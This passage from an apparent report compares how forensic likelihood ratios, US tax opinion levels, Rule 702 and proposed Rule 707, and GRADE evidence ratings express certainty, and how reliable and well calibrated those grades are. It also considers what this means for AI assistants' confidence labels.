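Laboratories can test a calculated ratio against known answers. SWGDAM cites Turing's rule that, if H2 is true, the probability of getting a ratio of *x* or more is at most 1/*x*. The rule holds because findings with a ratio of at least *x* are together at least *x* times more probable under H1 than under H2, and their total probability under H1 can't exceed 1. So if a laboratory runs the profiles of people who did not contribute to a DNA sample, no more than about 1 in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If 5% do, the calculation is overstating the evidence. Verbal scales can also overstate it, and Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) conclude in *Do evaluative statements in facial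 identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* that face examiners' phrases do so by several orders of magnitude.

*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) objects to having experts supply a likelihood ratio for jurors to use in updating their beliefs. Bayes' rule describes how one person should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio. It gives a juror no reason to adopt an expert's ratio, which depends on the expert's personal choices of data and model. The paper still accepts the ratio as a way to communicate, provided that experts show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions.

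The zipper case supports this advice. If Cuellar had guessed that there were 10 times as many tabs of other kinds, instead of 100 times as many, the likelihood ratio would have been 11 instead of 101, and the phrase on the European scale would have dropped from "moderately strong support" to "moderate support". The posterior odds would have stayed at 1 to 5 million, because the guess changes the prior odds by the same factor in the opposite direction. Jurors who heard only the phrase would not know that it depended on this guess.

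### "Identification" and "exclusion"

Examiners of fingerprints, firearms and handwriting have often given a categorical conclusion, such as "identification" or "exclusion", instead of a likelihood ratio. ENFSI objects that an identification goes beyond assessing the findings. An examiner can get from "these features would be rare in anyone else's print" to "this is the defendant's print" only by assuming something about the prior odds. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, even 99.9% certainty requires a likelihood ratio of about a million.

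Exclusions can be easier to defend because if the findings would be impossible under H1, the likelihood ratio is zero, and so are the posterior odds, whatever the prior odds. The Regulator allows categorical opinions for exclusions and for classifying a material when no plausible alternative remains, such as a powder that tests positive for a drug in several independent tests. The expert must still present the conclusion as an opinion and indicate how uncertain it is.

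An "exclusion" may be less absolute than it sounds. SWGDAM lets laboratories report an exclusion without giving the likelihood ratio when it falls below a set threshold, which should be no higher than 1/100. If other evidence had already put the odds at 100 to 1 that someone contributed to a sample, a ratio of 1/100 would only lower those odds to even.

US federal fingerprint examiners still use categorical conclusions, under the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020). According to the website Forensic Resources, the rules bar them from basing a "source identification" on uniqueness, from using the word "individualize", and from claiming that two prints share a source to the exclusion of all others. It's hard to see what "identification" can mean to a juror under these limits.

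*Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) explains how to turn such a conclusion back into a likelihood ratio. Researchers show examiners pairs of prints whose sources are known and count how often they give each answer. If examiners announced an identification for 90% of the pairs from the same finger and 0.2% of the pairs from different fingers (invented figures), an "identification" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.002, or 450. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, that again gives a 31% probability that the prints came from the same finger, although the word "identification" suggests 100%. Researchers could do the same for an AI assistant's yes-or-no answers, as long as the test questions resembled the real ones.

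### "Reasonable degree of scientific certainty"

American lawyers and judges often expect experts to hold their opinions "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The National Commission on Forensic Science concluded in *Use of the Term "Reasonable Scientific Certainty"* (2016) that the phrase has no scientific meaning. No discipline has defined how much certainty is "reasonable", and scientists and doctors don't routinely use the expression outside court.

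The Commission, a federal advisory body, traced the phrase to a 1935 case in which a lawyer asked a witness whether he could determine "with reasonable scientific certainty" why a boat had capsized. In 1969 a federal appeals court linked the phrase to whether expert evidence was admissible, without analysing what it meant. In a 2005 case about bite marks, another appeals court interpreted it as "more likely than not". The Commission thought jurors were more likely to understand it as 95% certain, or even as proof beyond reasonable doubt, in which case the phrase would not convey the same grade of certainty to a court and a jury.

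The National Commission on Forensic Science advised lawyers not to require experts to use the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty", and noted that the federal rules on expert evidence, including Rule 702, don't require it. It wanted experts to describe the examination, the uncertainty in the measurements or data, and the basis and limits of their opinion. After the Commission formally recommended this to the Attorney General, the Justice Department told its laboratories and prosecutors in September 2016 to stop using the phrase unless a judge or the law required it. The department has since written the ban into its testimony rules for fingerprint examiners.

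### Which questions fit a ratio and which fit GRADE

Reviewers can use GRADE to rate the evidence that a cholera vaccine prevents most cases, but that evidence can't show whether one vaccinated traveller's diarrhoea is cholera. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding about that traveller, such as a stool test result, favours cholera over other causes.

The low ends of the scales also differ. A GRADE rating of "very low" reflects weak evidence, but a likelihood ratio of 1 can come from excellent data. If large studies show that a symptom is equally common in people with and without a disease, a doctor can be sure that the symptom doesn't help diagnose it.

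The Regulator's "range of opinion" is the closest forensic counterpart to a GRADE rating. Experts judge whether other experts' opinions are likely to fall in a narrow, medium or broad range, based on the quality of the data, how controversial the assumptions are and how the expert has performed in tests. An English expert's report can therefore grade both how strongly the findings favour one side and how much other experts might disagree. An AI assistant that interpreted a test result would need both grades too, because one small study and 50 large ones can produce the same likelihood ratio.

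Diagnostic tests are the clearest medical use for a likelihood ratio. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people who have a disease and in 0.2% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 450. If a clinic screens 100,100 people, of whom 100 have the disease, the test is positive in 90 of them and in 200 healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has a 31% chance (90 in 290) of having the disease. For a patient whose symptoms already made the disease 50% likely, the same result would raise the probability to 99.8%. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.1, so it would still leave that patient with a 9% chance of having the disease.

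An expert witness can leave the prior odds to the jury, but a doctor has to estimate them. An assistant advising a doctor can therefore reasonably multiply the likelihood ratio by the prior odds and convert the result to a probability, provided it also states the prior odds it used. The physician treating probable septic shock would need a likelihood ratio for how strongly a blood test favours infection and a GRADE rating for the evidence that antibiotics within the hour save lives.

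Legal questions divide in a similar way. A likelihood ratio fits questions about one past event that may have left traces, such as whether the client signed a contract or whether an email came from a particular laptop. GRADE fits better when answering the question requires a body of studies, such as whether a chemical causes cancer in people exposed to it.

Neither fits the lawyer's question in the opening example, which was whether a court would order the client to hand over the chatbot conversations. No studies measure an average effect there, and the ruling hasn't happened yet, so there are no traces of it to examine. The lawyer could treat *Heppner* and *Warner* as findings, but nobody has the data to estimate how probable those two rulings were if the next court is going to protect the chats and how probable they were if it isn't.

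## How lawyers grade legal opinions and how courts test expert ones

Lawyers use statutes, regulations and earlier decisions to predict what a court will do, and most describe their confidence in whatever words seem to fit. US tax lawyers are the main exception. They use a ranked set of fixed phrases, because the penalty for a failed tax position depends partly on how well the law supported it. American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert witness's opinion, but they don't grade it.

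### What makes a legal conclusion more certain

The rank of the court matters most. A court must follow decisions from the courts above it, which lawyers call binding authority. Decisions from elsewhere are only persuasive, so the court may follow or ignore them. A federal trial judge in Ohio must follow the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for that region, but can ignore *Heppner* and *Warner*, the two rulings on chatbot conversations.

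Medical reviewers can combine ten small trials into one estimate, but a hundred trial-court rulings can't outweigh a single Supreme Court decision. An AI assistant that found nine cases for a client and one against could be badly wrong to report strong support if the one against came from the highest court.

Some of the other considerations look more like GRADE domains. Conflict between courts resembles inconsistency, and a poor fit between the earlier case and the client's facts resembles indirectness. *Heppner*, for example, concerned a consumer tool, so it is a weaker guide to a private system that a law firm set up. Settled disputes create something like publication bias because they leave no ruling, so the cases a lawyer can find may not be typical.

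Medicine has no good equivalent to the way later courts treat a case. A new clinical trial usually shifts an estimate a little, but a higher court can overrule a precedent in a day, as the Supreme Court did in June 2026 with the 91-year-old *Humphrey's Executor*.

### Citation signals and citator flags

American lawyers already attach a small grade to each citation. Under the *Bluebook*, the standard US citation manual, the word in front of a case tells the reader how closely it supports the sentence:

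- No signal means that the source states the point directly.
- *See* means that the source clearly supports the point, but the reader has to take a step of reasoning to get there.
- *Cf.* means that the source supports a different point, similar enough to help.
- *But see* means that the source clearly supports the opposite.

Lawyers use these signals to grade how well a source supports a claim. A lawyer who cites *Heppner* with no signal for "using AI destroys privilege" is claiming that the court said so, and it didn't. With *cf.*, the same citation might be fair. But a signal doesn't show whether the case is binding or whether its facts match, and often only the lawyer who chose the signal checks it before filing.

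Citators, chiefly KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis, are databases that track what later courts did with a decision. In KeyCite, a red flag means the case is no longer good law on at least one point, and a yellow flag means it has some negative history but no court has reversed or overruled it. KeyCite also warns about some cases that rely on an overruled decision.

A citator flag applies to the whole case, so a red one may concern a point that the lawyer isn't using. A case with no flag may be sound, or later courts may never have cited it. Flags also reflect past rulings, so one added only after an overruling could not have alerted the fired FTC commissioner's lawyer that *Humphrey's Executor* was in danger. Citator flags would be useful in an AI assistant, but users would have to know that an unflagged case can still be a bad answer to their question.

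### The opinion levels of US tax advice

Tax lawyers grade the conclusion as well as the citation. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) successfully challenges a deduction, the taxpayer owes the missing tax plus interest, and may also owe a penalty of 20% of that tax. Whether the penalty applies depends largely on how much support the deduction had, so the lawyer's written opinion states the level of support.

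| Opinion level | Definition in the penalty regulations | Usual percentage | Protection from the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will | None | 90% to 95% or more | No more than "more likely than not" gives |
| Should | None | About 70% to 80% | No more than "more likely than not" gives |
| More likely than not | A greater than 50% likelihood of being upheld | Over 50% | Part of the defence for tax shelters and for transactions that taxpayers must report specially |
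| Substantial authority | Supporting authorities are "substantial in relation to" the contrary ones | About 40% | Enough for an ordinary position, even if the taxpayer doesn't disclose it |
| Reasonable basis | "Significantly higher than not frivolous or not patently improper" | About 20% to 25% | Enough for an ordinary position if the taxpayer discloses it on the return |

Only the 50% comes from the regulations in the table. Practitioners worked out much of the rest by placing the other levels relative to it. In 1985 an American Bar Association ethics opinion allowed lawyers to advise a return position that had a "realistic possibility of success", which the association's tax section took to mean close to a one-in-three chance. The Treasury later wrote one in three into its rules for people who prepare returns, though that standard no longer applies. Substantial authority was supposed to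 be harder to meet than a realistic possibility but easier than "more likely than not", so practitioners guessed about 40%. Reasonable basis had to be below one in three. "Will" and "should" are market conventions, which clients ask for when a buyer, lender or insurer wants more assurance than the penalty rules require.

The regulations give more guidance on weighing the law than on numbers. Treasury Regulation section 1.6662-4 lists what counts as authority, including statutes, regulations, court cases and several kinds of IRS ruling. A source that explains how the law applies to the facts generally carries more weight than one that only states a conclusion, and a private IRS ruling more than ten years old usually carries very little. An adviser must consider the authorities on both sides and ignore the chance that the IRS won't audit the return.

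That last instruction makes the percentages conditional. A "should" opinion means the taxpayer has about a 75% chance of winning *if* someone challenges the position. The taxpayer's overall chance of keeping the money may be much higher.

Treatises and the opinions of tax professionals don't count as authority, however confidently they are stated. An AI assistant's answer wouldn't count either, because it isn't on the list of accepted authorities. The statutes and cases the assistant found might count, but a "should" grade on its conclusion wouldn't give them any more weight.

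#### One deduction in three places

Suppose that three consultants claim the same deduction, and that it cuts each one's tax from $200,000 to $140,000. Two federal appeals courts have decided the issue in thoughtful opinions. The court for the East allowed the deduction and the court for the West refused it. There is no other authority, and the deduction has nothing to do with a tax shelter. (The regions and the cases are invented.)

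The consultant in the East has the easiest case because favourable precedent from the taxpayer's own appeals court is automatically substantial authority. An adviser could probably write a "should" opinion, but a "will" opinion would be rash because the Supreme Court might take up the conflict and agree with the appeals court in the West.

In the South, the appeals court hasn't decided the question. The authorities are evenly matched, so the consultant's position probably has substantial authority. The IRS's position probably does too, because the regulation allows both sides to have it. Whether the adviser can raise the opinion to "more likely than not" depends on which court's reasoning seems better.

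The consultant in the West will almost certainly lose, because the trial courts there must follow their own appeals court and the US Tax Court does so too. But this consultant probably has substantial authority as well, because under the regulation advisers disregard where the taxpayer lives when they weigh court cases, apart from the special rule that helps the consultant in the East. Any of the three consultants who lost would owe the missing $60,000, but none should owe the $12,000 penalty.

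So a position can have "substantial authority" and perhaps a 5% chance of winning, in which case the usual 40% is misleading. "Substantial authority" describes the weight of the legal sources and "more likely than not" describes the likely result, although the percentages make them look like points on one scale. A position that rates high on one usually rates high on the other, but not always, so an assistant that used these levels would do better to report the two judgments separately than to convert both into a percentage.

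Other facts can matter more than the opinion's level. A taxpayer may escape the penalty by relying on a professional's opinion reasonably and in good faith, but not if the opinion rests on unreasonable assumptions or the taxpayer withheld relevant facts. No opinion, even one that says "will", protects against the penalty if a court finds that a transaction lacks economic substance, meaning roughly that it had no real purpose or effect apart from saving tax. That penalty is 20%, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction.

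#### Are the opinions calibrated?

It is very hard to measure whether tax positions with a "should" opinion win about 75% of the time, because opinions are confidential, most returns are never audited, and the parties settle many of the disputes that do arise.

Suppose a firm writes 1,000 "should" opinions, the IRS challenges 50 of the positions, 45 of those disputes settle, and the taxpayers win two of the five that reach judgment. That 40% success rate is low, but even if the true chance were 75% in each case, taxpayers would win two or fewer out of five about 10% of the time. The five cases also aren't a random sample, because the IRS has reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win.

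The levels may also be too high. A client who needs a "should" opinion to close a deal can look for another firm if the first one offers only "more likely than not", and nobody will ever test most of the opinions. But a firm that signs careless opinions risks malpractice claims and damage to its reputation. It's hard to estimate the size of any error from these incentives. The percentages show what tax lawyers mean by their phrases but aren't measured success rates, so a developer who trained an assistant to imitate tax opinions would be copying the vocabulary without any evidence that the levels are accurate.

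### Rule 702 and overstated conclusions

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert witnesses in US federal courts. Since December 2023 its text has required the party offering an expert to show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury or judge who decides the facts;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
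- the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

The 2023 amendment was largely a correction. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, many courts had left the requirements for the jury to weigh when the judge had to enforce them. The amendment also changed the last requirement to cover the expert's opinion itself, not just the methods behind it.

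Rule 702 sets a threshold for expert opinions. Those that barely meet it and those that easily meet it both reach the jury, with no label from the judge to distinguish them. The threshold also doesn't measure how strong an opinion is. A footwear examiner can satisfy the rule with a reliable finding that the evidence only slightly supports the prosecution, but shouldn't be able to satisfy it by claiming a certain match based on an untested method.

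"More likely than not" means different things in a tax opinion and in Rule 702. The tax lawyer predicts that a court would uphold the position, while the judge finds that the expert's testimony meets the conditions for admission. The judge may still think the expert is wrong. An AI assistant that wrote "meets the more-likely-than-not standard" would have to say which meaning it intended.

The official note to the 2023 amendment warns that jurors may be unable to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the method can support, so the judge has to check. It says forensic experts in particular should avoid claiming 100% certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", when their method is subjective. It also encourages judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where they can. The note doesn't prescribe a scale for experts to use instead, such as the verbal scales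 for likelihood ratios, and it still allows experts to testify to a particular degree of certainty where the law requires it.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses. If an expert uses an AI system to reach a conclusion, the judge can examine the system along with everything else the expert relied on. The difficulty comes when no expert testifies. The committee's example is facial recognition evidence from someone who "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works.

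The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone outside court told them. The committee thinks it probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's argument that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones are acceptable.

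The committee instead borrowed from Rule 702. Its 2025 draft of a new Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. One of the committee's examples was a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report indicates that a physician missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

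#### The objections

Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments the committee counted, three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported that several of the five witnesses at a January hearing raised concerns.

Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it could cover faxes and emails. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others wanted requirements written for AI from scratch, but the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, pointed out that this would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

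A more worrying objection was that the rule would backfire. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the goal but argued that the text would probably encourage parties to bring unreliable evidence to trial. If a rule sets out how to get AI output admitted without an expert, lawyers may start trying it. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who helped to develop the proposal, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right about the current law, but the objection could still hold, because lawyers can follow a written procedure more easily than they can use a gap in the rules.

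People also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro, speaking for the Justice Department at the committee's May 2026 meeting, said AI evidence without an expert was still only an anticipated problem and judges could handle it with their existing powers. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished a tool that copies the contents of a phone from one that analyses them to infer who knows whom. Copying may need no expert, but an expert would normally do the analysis. Her distinction is sensible and would apply equally to an AI assistant that retrieves a medical record and one that interprets it.

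#### The May 2026 redraft

Capra offered the committee three revised versions of Rule 707. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, which would have made the rule almost pointless because Rule 702 already covers experts. The members preferred a middle version, which "ordinarily" requires the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

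The redraft also replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", required advance notice to the other side, and wrote the Rule 702 requirements into the text. It dropped the exemption for simple instruments and added one for facts that a court can accept without proof, such as, in Capra's example, distances from Google Maps. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, which would clearly include an assistant that writes medical or legal opinions.

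Under the draft note, a judge would mainly ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it. The judge should also ask what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce the output.

The draft's passage on unexplainable systems may matter most for large language models. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Accepting measured performance as a partial substitute for an explanation seems right, since an assistant's written account of its reasoning may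 not describe how it actually reached the answer.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. The members agreed that the changes were large enough to require a new round of public comment, but they wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

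#### The autumn meeting

The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel on deepfakes, the other AI problem on the committee's agenda. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told members she didn't expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future.

The prospects for new rules had worsened by then. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials that autumn as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee, which must approve any proposal before it advances, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Until a rule passes, a federal judge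 who faces AI output without an expert must use the existing rules.

### An AI opinion that carries its own grade

If the diagnostic report in the committee's malpractice example ended with "Missed diagnosis. Certainty: high," the party offering it would have to show that the grade was reliable, like the rest of the output, because the redraft has no special provision for grades. The word "high" would not be enough to show this, just as an expert can't satisfy Rule 702 by sounding confident.

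A tested grade could still help. In an invented example, researchers check 800 of the system's earlier reports against the findings of a specialist panel. Of 400 reports graded "high", 380 were right, and of 400 graded "low", 220 were right. The system is wrong 25% of the time overall, which a judge might reasonably think is too high. But the report before the judge is graded "high", so the judge can consider the 5% error rate for reports with that grade instead of the rate for everything the system has written.

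The judge would then need to know how closely the tested reports resemble the case. If the reports came from adults and the patient was a child, the 5% might mean little. The lawyers would also want to know whether the system gives the same grade when run again on the same records, and which version of the model produced the original grade. If the developer doesn't keep old versions and records of their output, a well-tested grade could be useless in court.

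If only 280 of the 400 "high" reports had been right in the tests, the label would overstate certainty in the way the 2023 note warns about. A judge could exclude the report, or perhaps admit its findings without the word "high", much as some judges have restricted the words forensic experts may use. The draft note to Rule 707 also suggests telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable. An exhibit labeled only "certainty: high" would work against that instruction.

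The source of the grade matters too. If the system copied a "high" rating from a GRADE review, the opposing lawyer could rightly object that it was irrelevant to whether this physician missed this diagnosis.

These rules mostly don't apply to legal opinions. Judges decide for themselves what the law is and generally don't let experts testify about it. An assistant's view that the chatbot conversations "should be protected" might help the client decide whether to fight the request. To make that argument to the judge, the lawyer would have to cite *Warner*, describe its holding accurately, and answer *Heppner*.

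## How consistently professionals assign grades, and how well the grades hold up

Anyone who challenges an AI system's grades in court will ask how consistent and accurate they are, and it is fair to ask the same about the professionals whose scales the system would borrow. Two trained people who grade the same medical evidence often give different ratings, and those ratings only weakly predict which estimates will change after new trials. Firearms and face examiners state their conclusions in much stronger terms than their measured performance supports.

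### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters sort 100 outcomes into "low" and "high" certainty and agree on 80 of them. How impressive this agreement is depends on how often they use each grade. The table shows two invented reviews. In both, each rater grades ten outcomes "low" that the other grades "high".

| | Review A | Review B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters say "low" | 40 | 70 |
| Both raters say "high" | 40 | 10 |
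| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.38 |

In Review B, each rater calls 80 of the 100 outcomes low. Two people who did that at random would agree 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Review B, kappa is 0.12/0.32, or 0.38. A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

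Kappa is useless when a rater gives every outcome the same grade, because the observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is then zero, or undefined (zero divided by zero) if both raters give every outcome that same grade.

The intraclass correlation gives partial credit for near misses, so "high" against "moderate" counts as a smaller disagreement than "high" against "very low". The analyst turns the grades into numbers and calculates how much of their variation comes from differences between the outcomes and how much from the raters. If half comes from the outcomes, the correlation is 0.5. Averaging several raters cancels some of the noise. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has

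*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, the reliability of the average rating is 0.67 for two raters, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. Readers therefore can't interpret a published figure well without knowing whether it describes one rater or an average.

### How well GRADE raters agree

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tested four experienced reviewers on three systematic reviews from their own research centre. Two people graded each review independently. The table gives kappa where the researchers could calculate it and the percentage of matching answers where they couldn't.

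| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Rotator cuff tears (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The raters agreed well on consistency in two of the reviews, probably because they had a rule of thumb. They generally called results inconsistent if the I² statistic was above 50% and consistent if it was below 20%. To judge precision, they needed a minimal important difference, for which many clinical fields have no accepted figure. In the bronchiolitis review, one rater called all the evidence direct and the other agreed only 41% of the time. Raters also used the lowest grades differently. Some gave "low" to any outcome with at least one study and saved "very low" for outcomes with no evidence.

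Hartling and colleagues' raters disagreed this much even though they had the advantage of knowing the studies.

Reviewers disagree more when the evidence is complicated. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) found that experienced reviewers could reach very different overall grades from the same material. The existing instructions seemed adequate for randomized trials that reviewers could pool into one estimate, but reviewers agreed less when they couldn't pool the results. The researchers were particularly concerned about evidence that mixed trials with observational studies, outcomes measured differently across studies, and results that appeared to show no difference between treatments.

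Breaking the task into smaller questions helps with the factual parts. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, had seven reviewers, six of them without GRADE training or experience, answer a list of questions about 29 meta-analyses. Two reviewers assessed each meta-analysis, typically in half an hour. They agreed almost perfectly on imprecision, where Hartling and colleagues' raters had done so badly. But the checklist's questions covered sample sizes and the width of confidence intervals without explicitly requiring a clinical threshold, so they left out most of the hard judgment.

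The reviewers agreed less often than expected by chance (kappa below zero) on whether the patients and treatments in the trials fit the question. The actual disagreement may have been small. If each reviewer had judged just one of the 29 papers a poor fit, but not the same one, they would have agreed on 27 papers and still had a kappa slightly below zero.

#### One rater or two

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) reports the most favourable result. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group, which develops the system, did two training exercises and then rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by intuition and then with GRADE. Inter-rater reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

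Those figures appear to describe the average of two raters. Mustafa and colleagues also report 0.74 to 0.80 for three raters and 0.79 to 0.84 for four, almost exactly as the averaging formula predicts. By the same formula, a single student's ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49 and a single member's about 0.56. Meader and colleagues also describe the agreement between single raters in that study as moderate.

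The improvement over intuition is still large, which supports having a written procedure. But everyone gave the intuitive rating first, so part of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence a second time. After two exercises, the students did nearly as well as the people who develop the system. Reliability didn't improve when randomly paired raters discussed their grades and agreed on a joint one.

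In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, Wu, Chung and colleagues compared GRADE with their own rating system. They randomly assigned raters to learn one system or the other and had both groups rate the evidence in the same 100 Cochrane reviews.

| | GRADE | CHIMERAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Reliability of a pair's agreed rating | 0.52 | 0.78 |
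| Reviews rated low or very low | 77% | 10% |
| Reviews rated high (or very high, in CHIMERAS) | 11% | 54% |

GRADE's developers in the Mustafa study, like Wu and colleagues, had a reason to want their own rating system to do well. The bottom half of the table is more interesting because each group agreed reasonably well among themselves, yet one rated most of the evidence poor and the other rated most of it good. The labels may not mean quite the same thing in the two systems, but a doctor who read "high" in one report and "low" in another would not know that.

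#### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the figures are compared for the same number of raters. For one person using GRADE, reliability is about 0.5 to 0.56 in Mustafa et al., 0.38 in Wu et al., and 0.44 or 0.18 in Hartling et al. Hartling et al. also used kappa, which counts near misses as full disagreements unless the analyst weights it.

Measured reliability also depends on which evidence is graded. An intraclass correlation rises when the outcomes differ more from each other, so raters appear more reliable on a set that ranges from excellent to very poor than on one where three-quarters of the evidence is poor. Berkman and colleagues' results suggest that the pooled estimates in Mustafa and colleagues' study were also easier to grade than the mixed evidence in Hartling and colleagues' reviews. One trained rater is probably moderately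 reliable on straightforward evidence and less reliable on mixed evidence.

More recent examples also show uneven agreement. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 umbrella review, reports kappas for GRADE of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 between one reviewer and three colleagues. Although the team was checking its own work rather than conducting a reliability study, the reviewer's agreement with colleagues ranged from moderate to perfect. Experts also disagree in print. In *Response to commentary by Mattos et al. (2024)*, Crotty, Gartlehner and Viswanathan (2024) replied to critics who thought their GRADE ratings were too permissive and departed from the official guidance, some of which Gartlehner helped write.

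The usual remedy is a second rater. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid reviews methods series*, explain that under GRADE guidance, two people should grade independently and then resolve any disagreements. When time is short, they suggest having one person grade and a senior colleague check the reasons without reassessing the evidence. That is sensible, but someone who has seen the first grade can't give an independent second opinion. The same would be true of a clinician checking a grade written by an AI assistant.

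### Do high-certainty estimates survive new trials?

Raters could agree perfectly on a grade and still be wrong. Nobody can observe a treatment's true effect, so *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested whether estimates with higher grades changed less as trials accumulated.

The study started with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each with more than eight randomized trials. It recreated earlier stages of each one by pooling only the first few trials, then a few more, and so on. This produced 160 documents, which 13 professional reviewers from a US-led program graded without seeing the final results. Two reviewers graded each document and then agreed on a grade. The reliability of their grades before they agreed was 0.56.

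An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and neither gained nor lost statistical significance. In an earlier survey, 208 people who produce or use systematic reviews had said how often they expected estimates with each grade to stay stable. They expected at least 86% of estimates graded "high" to stay stable, but only 71% did on the strictest of three definitions of stability, and 76% on the other two. They expected no more than 33% of estimates graded "very low" to stay stable, but 54% did on the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations on all three definitions.

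The researchers also calculated how well the grades distinguished stable estimates from unstable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the stable estimate had the better grade about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This is a poor result, but it rests on a small sample. Only 17 documents got a high grade, so 76% means 13 of them. If the true rate were 86%, chance alone would produce 13 or fewer about one time in five. The study also included only documents from topics that ended up with many trials and a high rating, which left out early findings that later failed to hold up or that nobody followed up. The 54% for very low grades therefore probably overstates how often such estimates hold up in general.

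Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, avoided that selection by comparing 207 Cochrane reviews with their later updates. They conclude that low and very low ratings had 2.1 times higher odds of changing than higher ratings, where a change means a new rating, not a new estimate. However, their statistical test compares the number of reviews that moved up with the number that moved down. It would give the same result if all ratings were equally likely to change but twice as many reviews had started in the lower half of the scale.

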